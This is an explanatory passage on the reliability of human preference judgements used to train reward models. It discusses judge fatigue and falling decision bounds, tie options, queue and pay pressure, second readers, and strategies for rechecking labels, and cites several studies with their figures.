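Judging a long answer in parts, with a verdict on each, makes sense if the judge's bound falls while she works on an item. In the illustration, if she starts afresh every two minutes, her bound never drops below 1, whereas it would otherwise have reached 0.5 after eight minutes. Splitting also makes her look at the later parts and record an early error before it can fade. It doesn't help a judge who starts every item with a low bound, and the additional verdicts may tire her further. She could also miss a contradiction between two parts.

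Small differences can also get lost. *JudgmentBench* split the judgement by criterion rather than by passage, and about three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons were ties. Judging with rubrics took more than twice as long as making a single overall comparison and was worse at identifying the better output.

An "undecided" option helps with close pairs. The judge can report that she found too little evidence instead of lowering her bound until some small difference decides the matter. But the option doesn't help a judge who committed before reaching a late error, or a tired one who quickly reached a low bound, because neither feels undecided. Judges under pressure can also use it to finish an item quickly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), judges comparing the aesthetic quality of items declared ties in 0% to 26% of cases, and those who declared more ties agreed less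 with the consensus. About 26% of the MultiPref judgements are ties, and Kaufmann and colleagues left them out of both training and testing, which loses the information that two answers were about equally good.

Hiding the queue can help only if judges respond to seeing it. It also removes information they may need, since the best policy when many people are waiting is to settle for less certainty. A flat fee per batch can create the same pressure without any counter, because each extra minute spent on an item lowers a judge's hourly earnings. Paying by the hour may therefore matter more than changing what the screen shows.

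When a judge's bound falls within each item, it makes sense to have a second judge read the slow items. If a slow label is 62% likely to be correct and a second judge with a fixed bound of 1.5 agrees with it, the shared verdict is 88% likely to be correct. If the second judge also took eight minutes and her bound fell just as far, the shared verdict is only 73% likely to be correct. More readings won't help if the pair is a toss-up.

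People often change their verdicts when they judge the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten judges repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of them. When they had first reported only a slight preference, they chose the same side 59% of the time. If every verdict had the same chance of being correct and the two readings were independent, these figures would correspond to accuracies of about 80% and 71%. Both assumptions are doubtful, especially where the choice is partly a matter of taste.

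Rechecking only slow items would miss most of a tired judge's errors, because she labels quickly. It would be better to recheck items from late in her session. If a judge hurries when the queue is long, it would be better to recheck items from busy periods. A developer who doesn't yet know which problem the judges have could start by having fresh judges relabel a random sample of all items and seeing where the verdicts change.
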